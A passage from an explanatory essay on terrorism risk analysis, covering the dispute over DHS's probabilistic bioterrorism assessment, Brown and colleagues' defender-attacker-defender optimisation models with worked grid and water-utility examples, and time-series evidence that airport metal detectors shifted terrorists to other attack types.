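The department also complained that the committee had changed its mind. In an interim report in early 2007, the committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had not yet received the full assessment by then. DHS replied that the chairman and another key member had been reading it since October 2006.

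DHS had also run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree that scored the weapons against several criteria, and said it confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. This suggests most of the ranking did not depend on the tree's details, but both methods could still be wrong about what terrorists would choose.

DHS (2008) attached to its review a letter from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled seven prominent experts. Five, including RAND's Henry Willis, agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add others. The seven were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll is evidence of support for the general approach but not for how DHS had applied it.

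For its 2008 assessment, DHS corrected the formula for repeated attacks. It said the error had never affected the ranking because it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total. DHS also added indirect economic losses and environmental damage to the consequences it counted. It continued to report relative risk because White House officials had said they needed it. However, it used an improved formula that a committee member had helped develop.

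DHS had made less progress on the main criticism. It had planned and budgeted for several studies of decision-analysis methods in the 2009 financial year. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its later assessments, which were due every two years. DHS thus committed to looking at other ways of modelling terrorists' decisions, but it did not say that it would stop asking experts for the probabilities.

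In 2011, Brown and Cox wrote that the department was still promoting expert judgements of threat, vulnerability and consequence instead of models of what attackers know and do. It also required grant applicants to submit charts of threat against consequence. Analysts elsewhere also kept using event trees. *Application of Event Tree Analysis to Explosive Terrorism Risk* (Hawkins, Zeleznik and colleagues, 2017) recommended them for breaking a bombing into steps whose probabilities are easier to estimate.

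### The case for assigning probabilities

The dispute moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*. In 2010, Steven Bennett, who had managed the assessment for DHS, joined Ezell, von Winterfeldt and two others to defend the method. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, wrote the reply with Tony Cox, another risk analyst.

Ezell and colleagues argued that a probability is a statement of someone's belief, given what they know. An engineer who puts the chance of a pump failing at 1% relies on maintenance records, while an intelligence analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 1% relies on intercepted messages and past behaviour. Both would revise their figures on learning something new, such as that the pump had a crack. The basis for the terrorism estimate is harder to spell out, but Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between the two cases.

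They also pointed out that officials will act on intelligence whether or not it includes numbers, and that words can be worse than numbers. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The State Department had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against.

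Ezell and colleagues called the expected loss, the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a useful first indicator of risk. Like Willis and colleagues, they thought threat was the hardest term to estimate. But experts who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is may still be able to compare its difficulty with that of a "dirty bomb" attack, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material, and judge which is more likely.

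To account for terrorists adapting to defences, Ezell and colleagues proposed estimating attack probabilities under the existing defences and reassessing them whenever those defences change. If airlines install protection against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, terrorists may lose interest in such missiles. However, it is often impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone what they think of it. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommended showing officials both the original and revised estimates.

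Their account of probability is coherent, and the Yugoslavia case is a good reason to prefer numbers to vague phrases. But a defender choosing among defences needs the probability of each attack under each defence, including defences not yet built. A baseline estimate gives the probabilities only under the existing defence, so an official who uses it to compare new ones is assuming that attackers will behave as before.

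Ezell and colleagues also noted that analysts could draw the tree in four ways, depending on whether they treated each side's moves as decisions or as chance events, and held that no single way was correct. They agreed with Brown and Cox that attackers adapt and that analysts could model attackers' decisions. The two sides disagreed about how useful a probability is when the expert who supplies it knows less than the attacker.

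### Estimates that change the attack

In Brown and Cox's first two examples, the attacker reads the defender's ranking of possible attacks. One of these attackers picks whichever attack is in the middle of the list, so no ranking is correct once the attacker has seen it. If the experts anticipate this and move that attack to the top, another takes its place in the middle, and the attacker chooses that one instead.

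The other attacker trusts the defender's judgement and tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, so a good record of predictions would not be evidence of the defender's skill.

In both cases the experts might produce the same list for the same reasons, such as the technical difficulty of each attack, which Ezell and colleagues had suggested comparing. The list's accuracy depends on how the attacker uses it, and the formula for risk leaves that out.

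The estimate of vulnerability has a similar gap when a patient attacker waits for a day when success is nearly certain. Suppose the chance of success changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. An attacker who insists on at least 90% will wait ten days on average and then succeed 95% of the time. One who accepts anything above 20% will usually attack on the first or second day and succeed 60% of the time. An analyst who averages over all days gets 50%, which is too low for both attackers.

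The chance of success an attacker waits for may depend on the defender's published estimate of vulnerability. Suppose that estimate is 60%. An attacker who treats it as the highest possible value, and thinks all lower values equally likely, will expect about 30% and may decide to attack once the chance of success reaches that level. If the defender cuts the published estimate to 30%, the attacker's threshold falls to 15%, because it is always half the estimate.

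Keeping the estimates secret would prevent most of these problems, and DHS had classified its 2006 assessment. Brown and Cox therefore needed examples of problems that arise even when the attacker has never seen the defender's estimates.

### Attack records that hide who attacked

In one such example, a defender has records of about 2,100 past attacks of two types, A and B, and can improve protection against only one type. Type A looks far more dangerous in the pooled figures, because 46% of type A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of type B attacks.

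The attackers know something that the records don't include. Some attacks were the work of well-trained elite members, and others the work of ordinary ones. Separating the two groups reverses the comparison:

| Attackers | Type A: successes / attempts | Type A: success rate | Type B: successes / attempts | Type B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 505 / 1,100 | 0.46 | 110 / 1,011 | 0.11 |
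| Elite | 500 / 1,000 | 0.50 | 10 / 11 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 | 0.05 | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |

Each group did better with type B. Type A has the higher rate overall only because elite members carried out 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attacks, while ordinary members carried out nearly all the type B attacks. Similarly, a hospital that takes the most serious cases can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it treats every kind of patient better. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

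If the defender strengthens protection against type A, attackers may move to type B. An analyst using the pooled figures would welcome this, because if all 2,111 attacks had been of type B and had succeeded at the pooled rate for that type, there would have been about 230 successes instead of the actual 615. But if each group had kept its own success rate for type B, there would have been about 1,029, two-thirds more than the actual number.

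The records in the example are accurate, and the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's plans in advance. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the analyst needs to know which attackers would switch and how well they would do. The pooled success rate mixes the difficulty of an attack with the skill of the people who have tried it.

However, the example relies on only 11 elite attacks of type B. Brown and Cox do not explain why elite members chose type A about 99% of the time if type B was so much more likely to succeed. Perhaps type A did more damage, or perhaps the elite used type B only when it was unusually easy. In the second case, their success rate with it would drop if they always used it. The defender would still be wrong to trust the pooled figures, but moving elite attackers to type B might be less disastrous than the table suggests.

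### Two plans and an attacker who does research

Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows what can go wrong when both sides start with the same information. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and so will choose the plan more likely to work.

The defender can't prevent either attack but can limit the deaths. With no defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can afford heavy protection against one plan or light protection against both:

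| Defence | Deaths if plan A succeeds | Deaths if plan B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Plan B is twice as likely to succeed, so a defender who forecasts the attacker's choice from these figures will expect B and defend it heavily. Whether that is right depends on what the attacker can learn before choosing.

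Suppose first that the attacker can learn nothing useful. The attacker chooses B, which succeeds 60% of the time. Defending B heavily gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06 million lives. Defending both lightly gives 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12 million. The forecast is right, and acting on it halves the expected loss.

The same is true if research refines the estimates only a little. Brown and Cox suppose that it might change B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%. The attacker still chooses B, because B's lower estimate of 40% is above A's higher estimate of 35%.

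Next, suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether B would work, but can't learn anything about A. There is a 60% chance that the research shows B will work, in which case the attacker carries it out and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that it shows B will fail. The attacker then turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. So the chance of a successful B attack is 0.6, and the chance of a successful A attack is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The expected losses are:

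- Defend B heavily: (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.12 × 1) = 0.18 million
- Defend both lightly: (0.6 + 0.12) × 0.2 = 0.144 million

Plan B is still the more likely attack. But plan A succeeds 12% of the time against an unprotected target, and those successes account for two-thirds of the loss when the defender has concentrated on B.

Finally, suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether each plan would work, and chooses A if both would. The chance of an A attack is 0.3. The attacker uses B only if A would fail and B would work, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If neither would work, the attacker stays at home. The expected losses are now:

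- Defend B heavily: (0.3 × 1) + (0.42 × 0.1) = 0.342 million
- Defend both lightly: (0.3 + 0.42) × 0.2 = 0.144 million

Defending A heavily does worse than either of these options under all three assumptions, which leaves two defences to compare:

| What the attacker can learn | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected loss, B defended heavily | Expected loss, both defended lightly |
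|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 0.06 million | 0.12 million |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.18 million | 0.144 million |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.342 million | 0.144 million |

The probabilities in the second and third columns form what Brown and Cox call an uncertainty set, which contains all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. A defender who does not know what research the attacker can do has no single correct probability to put into the formula. Under Brown and Cox's softer version of minimax, the defender chooses the defence whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. That loss is 0.342 million lives for defending B heavily and 0.144 million for defending both lightly, so the defender should spread the protection.

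The attacker in this example never reacts to the defence or sees the defender's estimates, so keeping the assessment secret would make no difference. The forecast fails because the attacker will have information at the time of the attack that nobody has when the defender must choose.

The attacker's research also changes the vulnerability figure. Plan B has a 60% chance of working, but an attacker who checks first will carry it out only if it will work, so every plan B attack succeeds. An analyst who learned that a plan B attack was 60% likely, but still gave it a 60% chance of success, would underestimate the loss.

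By Brown and Cox's own figures, the expected loss is higher when the attacker can research both plans than when the attacker can't do research, whichever of the two defences the defender has chosen. Research lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, because the attacker sometimes gives up, but it raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 60% to 100%. Brown and Cox therefore went too far in writing that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans.

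The advantage of spreading the protection also depends on the numbers. In the second case, spreading is better only if light protection keeps the deaths from a successful attack below 250,000. In the third case, much of the difference comes from assuming that the attacker chooses A when both plans would work. If the attacker chose B instead, the loss from defending B heavily would fall from 0.342 million to 0.18 million. But an attacker who could see the defences and wanted to kill as many people as possible would choose A, because the defender has left it unprotected.

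A defender willing to estimate the chance that the attacker can do the research could still use probabilities. If the attacker either can learn nothing or can research B, defending B heavily has the lower expected loss unless the chance of research is above 62.5%. If the attacker might be able to research both plans, the threshold falls to about 23%. Ezell and colleagues could reasonably say that this is just a more careful way of conditioning on current knowledge. Brown and Cox could answer that the defender may have no sound basis for putting the chance at 10% instead of 50%, and that this is why they prefer to compare worst cases.

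### How much the examples prove

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that toy examples did not show the alternatives would work on the scale of a real terrorism assessment. They also thought it obvious that intelligence analysts, when estimating the probability of an attack, consider what terrorists know.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. An analyst with only the pooled attack records could think hard about the attackers' point of view and still recommend the wrong defence. They also defended their use of toy examples on the grounds that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

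They were right that estimating an attack is fundamentally different from estimating a pump failure. If it weren't, an attacker's private research would not matter, and the two-plan example shows that it can. But that example doesn't show how often assigned probabilities fail, and in it the forecast gave the better defence when the attacker could not learn more than the defender. Assigned probabilities may therefore work reasonably well against attackers who have little opportunity to investigate or who stick to a familiar method. They are most likely to mislead when attackers can test several options before choosing, especially if the defender has left some of those options unprotected.

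Ezell and Collins also had a point about scale, because showing that one method can fail does not show that its replacement will do better with thousands of scenarios and poor intelligence. Brown and Cox could list every possibility in their uncertainty set because they had invented the attacker. An analyst facing a real attacker might leave out the kind of research that matters, or include so many possibilities that the worst case is always a disaster.

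The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that experts forecast political events and conflicts slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell and Collins pointed to a US military research programme for predicting international crises, which had set standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision.

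Brown and Cox responded by quoting O'Brien's 2010 evaluation of that programme. Simple models came close to those standards mostly by predicting that recent conditions would continue. If a country has nine peaceful years and then a war breaks out, a model that always predicts "no change" is right nine times out of ten but misses the war, the event it was most needed to predict. O'Brien warned that such models miss every new outbreak of conflict and every end to one.

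This evidence is a reason to distrust forecasts with high overall scores, including forecasts of terrorism, since most days pass without an attack. But predicting wars is a different task from judging which of several attacks a terrorist group would find easiest, and intelligence analysts may have secret information that the experts in Tetlock's research did not. Brown and Cox said nobody had ever shown that expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence produced better results than chance. Attacks with the weapons in the 2006 assessment are too rare to test such estimates well.

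## Protecting infrastructure against the worst affordable attack

Gerald Brown, who joined Cox in arguing against assigning probabilities to attacks, had already helped build an alternative. His group at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, modelled attacks on power grids, pipelines and borders without using attack probabilities. The planner assumes a budget for the attacker, finds the most damaging attack within it, and judges each defence by how much damage the attacker could still do.

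In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) explained why the usual reliability checks were not enough. A power grid normally passes if it can still meet all demand after any one component fails. Fault-tree analysis identifies the combinations of failures most likely to bring a system down, but it counts the system as robust if their combined probability is low enough. An attacker with four teams can break four components at once, however unlikely they are to fail together by chance.

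### Defend, attack, recover

The group's fullest model has three moves. The defender chooses a defence d within a budget. The attacker sees it and chooses an attack a within a separate budget. The operator of the system then limits the harm as well as possible, for instance by rerouting power or distributing vaccine. The defender's problem is to

minimise over d the maximum over a of [damage(d, a) − best mitigation(d, a)]

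Here damage(d, a) is the loss before the operator responds, and best mitigation(d, a) is the most the operator can then take off it.

The group calls this a defender-attacker-defender model. It also uses two-level versions that leave out one of the moves. An attacker-defender model leaves out the defender's first move, so it shows which components matter most in the system as it stands. Brown and colleagues applied one to the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where two storage sites feed a network of pipelines. Destroying those two sites stopped all output. If the defender protected a backbone of critical components, an attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half.

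A defender-attacker model leaves out the recovery. It suits targets whose losses simply add up, such as a set of subway stations.

The National Academies' 2008 review of the bioterrorism assessment included an appendix by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, with a small example of all three moves. The defender can buy programmes A, B and C, which cost 2, 3 and 5, but only in certain combinations. The attacker has three possible attacks, and the operator has two ways of responding:

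| Programmes | Cost | Damage from attacks 1, 2 and 3 | Damage after the best response | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 10, 5, 7 | 9, 5, 7 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 6, 8, 7 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 5 | 6 |
| A and B | 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 3, 2, 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 8 | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 2 | 5 |

With a budget of 5, the defender should buy A and B. The worst cases in the table are for an operator who can tell which attack has happened before responding. Those in the appendix are more cautiously calculated for an operator who can't be sure and must divide the effort between the two responses. This raises the worst case from 6 to 6.5 for B and from 3 to 3.5 for A and B, but doesn't change the best purchase for any budget.

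The best purchase with a budget of 2 is A, but with a budget of 3 it is B alone. A planner following a priority list with A at the top would buy A and have too little left for B. The 2006 paper criticized the US military's ranked lists of assets to defend for the same reason. Similarly, a town with one bomb-disposal truck should station it in the centre, but a town with two should probably put them in two other places.

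### The data and the calculation

The model needs an estimate of the damage for every pairing of defence and attack, the effect of each response, and the resources available to both sides. Experts still have to supply much of this, but Brown and colleagues would ask them what attackers can do and what resources each step would use up, instead of how likely attackers are to choose a particular attack. They argued that estimating the damage for every pair would be no harder than the work DHS had already done for its 2006 assessment, and that analysts who can't make such estimates "have no business doing risk analysis". They also argued that a shorter, less detailed list of attacks would make the process efficient.

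For a network, nobody could fill in such a table by hand. There are about 860,000 ways to choose four power lines out of 69 to attack, and more than 8 billion ways to choose eight to protect. The modeller instead describes how the operator runs the network and has a computer work out the best way to run whatever survives an attack. In the simplest case, the attacker's problem is

maximise over x the minimum over y of Σ (cₖ + pₖxₖ)yₖ

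where yₖ is the flow through line k, cₖ is the cost of each unit of flow, and xₖ is 1 if the attacker hits the line and 0 otherwise. The penalty pₖ is so high that the operator never uses a line that the attacker has hit. The flows must also meet demand, with a charge for any shortfall, and stay within each line's capacity.

Standard software cannot directly solve a problem that maximises a minimum. But the operator's problem is a linear programme, meaning that its costs and limits are all proportional to the flows. Every linear programme has a "dual", a related problem with the same optimal value, and the dual of a minimisation is a maximisation. The modeller can therefore replace the operator's problem with its dual, which leaves a single maximisation that the software can solve.

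The penalty makes this substitution easier. If an attack instead cut a line's capacity to zero, the dual would multiply the attacker's choices by the value of the lost capacity, and such products are harder for the software to handle.

Adding the defender's first move brings back the difficulty, since the defender is trying to minimise what the attacker maximises. Brown and colleagues solve the larger problem with a procedure that they compare to a repeated wargame. In the example with programmes A, B and C, and enough money for any permitted combination, it runs as follows:

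1. The defender buys nothing. The attacker replies with attack 3, which does 10 units of damage.
2. The defender finds the best defence against attack 3 alone, which is B and C. This would reduce the damage to 2, but the attacker switches to attack 1 and does 5.
3. The defender finds the best defence against both attacks, which is A and B. This leaves 3.5, and the attacker can find no reply that does more.

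At each step, the answer is at most the damage left by the best defence tried so far, and at least the damage left by the best defence against only the attacks seen so far. The procedure stops when these two limits meet.

In 2006 the group could solve its three-level grid model only for a modest test system. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) presents a similar procedure for a transport network. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) uses a sequence of such models to measure resilience by how much function a system loses in a disruption.

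### Protecting eight lines of a power grid

The test system was a fictional grid with 48 nodes and 69 power lines, published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Brown and colleagues let the attacker cut four lines and the defender make eight lines invulnerable. They counted each megawatt-hour of unmet demand as a loss of $1,000.

| Defence | Loss per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
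| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the original worst attack, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best defence protected only two of the four lines cut in the worst attack on the undefended grid. The attacker could still have cut the other two, but did more damage by cutting four lines that were not in the original attack. A natural alternative, protecting all four of the original lines and spending the rest of the budget as well as possible, left a loss almost 28% higher than the best defence did.

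The rule of thumb fails because it uses half the budget to stop one attack, even though protecting two of the lines targeted is enough to make the attacker prefer a different attack. The value of protecting a line depends on which other lines the defender protects and how the operator can reroute power.

The figures come from a simplified test. The attacker could hit only power lines, all of which took equally long to repair, and demand stayed constant. The defender also had to know that the attacker could make four cuts. Brown and colleagues advised planners who don't know the attacker's resources to solve the model for a range of them, and to use some common sense when choosing improvements.

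### One budget for floods and attackers

Infrastructure also fails by accident, and a defence chosen for the worst attack may do little about that. Suppose a water company has three sites and can afford to protect one of them completely, against both accidents and attacks:

| Site | Loss if it fails | Natural failures per year | Expected natural loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | £100 million | 1% | £1 million |
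| Pumping station | £80 million | 20% | £16 million |
| Control centre | £60 million | 5% | £3 million |

The pumping station stands beside a river and floods about one year in five. A planner who weights each loss by its probability will protect it, because it accounts for £16 million of the £20 million expected annual loss, but a planner who uses minimax to limit the worst loss from an attacker who can hit one site will protect the treatment works.

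| Site protected | Remaining expected natural loss per year | Worst remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping station | £4 million | £100 million |
| Treatment works | £19 million | £80 million |
| Control centre | £17 million | £100 million |

Neither planner's choice protects well against both natural failures and attacks. Protecting the pumping station leaves an attacker free to cause the largest loss. Protecting the treatment works reduces the loss from the worst attack by £20 million, but the company keeps losing an average of £19 million a year to natural failures, instead of the £4 million it would lose with the pumping station protected.

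The choice depends on how likely an attack is, which the minimax calculation leaves out. If p is the chance of an attack in a year, and an attacker always picks the unprotected site where an attack would do the most damage, the total expected loss in millions of pounds is 4 + 100p with the pumping station protected and 19 + 80p with the treatment works protected. The two are equal when p is 0.75, so the company should protect the treatment works only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 75% a year. At a more ordinary 2%, following minimax would raise the expected loss from £6 million to £20.6 million.

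This is the strongest objection to treating an attack as certain. A planner can reasonably make that assumption when dividing a budget that is only for defence against attackers, but not when the same money could prevent floods. However, the company only needs to judge whether the chance of an attack is above or below 75%, and intelligence too poor to distinguish 1% from 5% may be good enough for that.

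A planner who considered only which site to fortify would miss options that might reduce losses from both natural failures and attacks. Suppose that, for the same money, the company could buy mobile equipment that halves the loss wherever a failure happens. The expected natural loss would be £10 million a year and the worst attack would cost £50 million. Both losses are lower than if the company protected the treatment works. The equipment is also better overall than protecting the pumping station if the chance of an attack is above 12%.

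### An attacker who knows everything

The model also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system and its defences. Brown and colleagues called this assumption strong but prudent. They cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual, according to which readers could gather at least 80% of the information about an enemy from public sources. The researchers also had teams of military officers studying at the school plan attacks using only public information, and found that it was often enough.

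This is good evidence that attackers can learn where pipelines and power lines are, but weaker evidence that they can learn where a patrol will be tonight. The group's study of the border near Yuma, Arizona, shows how much it can matter whether they know about the defenses. With no improvements, the estimated chance of detecting someone crossing from Mexico was 4%. Two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised it to 11% when the person could see them all. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%.

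Brown and colleagues warned that the absolute percentages were questionable and that people crossing would eventually learn about the trap. A defender can preserve some surprise by varying patrols at random. But a planner who assumed everyone could see every sensor would have no reason to hide any.

Secrecy does not always help, however. In their appendix on bioterrorism, Brown and colleagues suggested that defenders hide their ability to respond to an attack if revealing it would change which attack looked most damaging. But a defender who can respond about equally well to every attack should publicise this, in the hope of deterring them all.

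### An attacker who wants what the defender fears

In the model, the attacker wants to cause the same kind of loss that the defender wants to avoid. The National Academies committee thought this assumption fit al-Qaeda, but acknowledged that other terrorists might have different priorities. It argued that an attacker with some other aim would do less damage, which "improves the results for the defender". The worst case is therefore an upper bound on the loss. The committee accepted that planning for the worst case was very conservative but considered it good management.

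The reply is correct for the attacks and losses in the model. If the worst of those attacks would cost the water company £80 million, an attacker who chooses a site for some other reason can't cost it more than that. But an attacker with a larger budget, or a method the planner left out, could cause a greater loss. An attacker who wanted to cause fear might also do a kind of harm that a model of lost megawatts doesn't include.

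Choosing the defence with the lowest bound does not guarantee the lowest loss, even when the bound is correct. Suppose the water company has followed minimax and protected the treatment works, which gives a bound of £80 million. Some former employees want to embarrass the company's managers and are interested only in the control centre. Their attack causes a £60 million loss, which is within the bound, but protecting the treatment works did nothing to reduce it. Protecting the control centre would have prevented the loss entirely, even though the bound for that defence was £100 million.

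To make long sequences of moves solvable, modellers may let an attacker split an all-or-nothing decision into fractions, such as half-releasing a pathogen. This can loosen the bound further because it gives the attacker options that don't exist in reality. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that doing this for all the later stages of the government's bioterrorism assessment could in some cases produce "extremely weak bounds".

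One alternative is to estimate the probability of each attack but let it change with the defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, start with every plausible way of attacking a site, whether or not any intelligence points to it. They then estimate the likelihood of each attack from how attractive it would look to the adversary compared with the others. Protecting one target makes the others relatively more attractive. The estimates also account for some targets being less visible than others.

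This can change the water company's decision. Suppose attackers choose between the two unprotected sites in proportion to the loss each would cause. An attack would then cost £71 million on average if the company protects the treatment works and £85 million if it protects the pumping station. Protecting the treatment works now saves £14 million per attack instead of £20 million, but adds £15 million a year to the expected natural loss. The company should therefore protect the pumping station even if it expects an attack every year.

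### Putting chance back into the model

The simplest models also assume that an attack on an undefended target always works and an attack on a defended one always fails. Zhuang and Bier (2007) relaxed this by making the probability of damage depend on the attacker's effort and the defender's investment.

Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, of the US Military Academy at West Point, kept the three moves but combined them with probabilistic risk assessment. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they objected to treating an adversary's decisions as chance events, because doing so can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. They still saw an important role for probability in assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack.

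A model of this kind adds the choices of the defender and the operator to the sort of decision tree that the National Research Council proposed. The analyst works backwards. For each possible outcome, the operator picks the response that leaves the smallest loss. The analyst averages those losses over the chance events, such as whether a bomb goes off or a sensor detects it, using their probabilities. The attacker then picks the attack with the highest average, and the defender picks the defence that makes this highest average as low as possible. In symbols, the defender's problem becomes

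minimise over d the maximum over a of E[damage(d, a) − best mitigation(d, a)]

where E is the average over the chance events.

Suppose the water company's engineers estimate that an attack on the treatment works would succeed only half the time, because the works has several independent safety systems, while attacks on the other two sites would succeed 90% of the time. An attack would then cause an average loss of £50 million at the treatment works, £72 million at the pumping station and £54 million at the control centre. If the company protected the treatment works, an attacker could still cause an average loss of £72 million, but protecting the pumping station would reduce that to £54 million. The pumping station is now the best site to protect against both attacks and floods.

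The two threats lead to the same choice here because of the invented probabilities. If an attack on the treatment works succeeded more than 72% of the time, minimax would again favour protecting the treatment works. But engineers and red teams can test that success rate, which is easier than finding out which site a stranger intends to attack.

The calculation still assumes that the attacker knows no more than the engineers. But an attacker may do research before choosing between two plans, as in Brown and Cox's example. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the treatment works would succeed. If the company has protected the pumping station, the attacker hits the treatment works when that attack would succeed and the control centre when it wouldn't. The average loss is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 54), or £77 million. Protecting the treatment works instead would have kept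 it to £72 million.

Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to deal with this kind of uncertainty. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants, believes and can do, and to how the opponent makes decisions. The analyst then solves the problem from the opponent's point of view to get a probability for each action the opponent might take. The water company's analyst would have to estimate the chance that the attacker can do the research. If attackers are the only threat considered, protecting the pumping station remains the better choice unless that chance is above about 78%.

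## Metal detectors and hijackings: evidence on whether attackers switch

Attacker-defender models assume that an attacker who finds one target protected will move to the next best. If real attackers usually gave up instead, planners could worry less about the targets they leave unguarded. Researchers have had few chances to check this assumption. A 2006 review of counterterrorism research found "almost a complete absence" of high-quality evaluations, according to a summary published by Public Safety Canada. Airline passenger screening, which the United States made compulsory in 1973, is one of the few defences that researchers have studied repeatedly.

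By then hijacking had become common. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, counted 39 hijackings of flights from US airports in 1969. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and others wanted money. In November 1971 a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000, parachuted out of the plane and was never found.

US airports installed metal detectors on January 5, 1973, and a month later the government required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. Only two hijackings began at US airports that year. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, estimated that without compulsory screening, and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that occurred. But a study of hijackings alone can't show whether would-be hijackers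 did something else instead.

### The 1993 study

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at the other attacks too. They used quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988, divided by method, and estimated the effects of six policies. Their results for three of them were:

| Policy | Attacks that fell | Attacks that rose |
|---|---|---|
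| Metal detectors in airports | Hijackings, incidents involving diplomats | Kidnappings, barricade missions, assassinations |
| Stronger embassies (long-run effect) | Barricade missions | Assassinations |
| US "get tough" laws of 1984 and raid on Libya in 1986 | No noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests | None reported |

In a barricade mission, attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage. Fortifying an embassy makes this harder but does little to protect an ambassador on the way to work.

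Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, much like businesses, have limited resources and will turn to similar types of attack if one type requires more resources than before. Households do the same when they buy chicken because the price of beef has gone up.

In a 2006 review, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined the results of five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, they found that tighter security reduced hijackings by about 6.3 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. The effect on the total number of attacks was not statistically significant.

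These figures look like one-for-one switching, but they are weaker evidence than five separate studies would provide, because four of the five used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, and probably counted many of the same attacks. The total also counts every attack equally, although a hijacking might endanger a hundred passengers and an assassination might kill one person. In an article by the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater.

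### Separating a switch from a trend

Kidnappings might have been increasing anyway, so comparing averages before and after 1973 would not show whether metal detectors had an effect. Suppose a country has 5, 6, 7 and 8 kidnappings in the four quarters before it installs metal detectors, and 9, 10, 11 and 12 in the four quarters after. The average rises from 6.5 to 10.5, but only because kidnappings were already increasing by one a quarter. If the later figures were 13, 14, 15 and 16, kidnappings would have jumped to four above the old trend when the country installed the detectors. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) call this kind of jump a change in level. They call it a change in slope when a series starts rising or falling at a different rate.

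Intervention analysis tests for such changes. Hays (2024), in *Time Series Analysis*, describes it as a test of whether the mean of a series shifts, temporarily or permanently, when a particular event occurs. Enders and Sandler combined it with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type. A simple version with only two types would be:

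hₜ = a₁ + b₁₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁₂kₜ₋₁ + c₁Dₜ + error

kₜ = a₂ + b₂₁hₜ₋₁ + b₂₂kₜ₋₁ + c₂Dₜ + error

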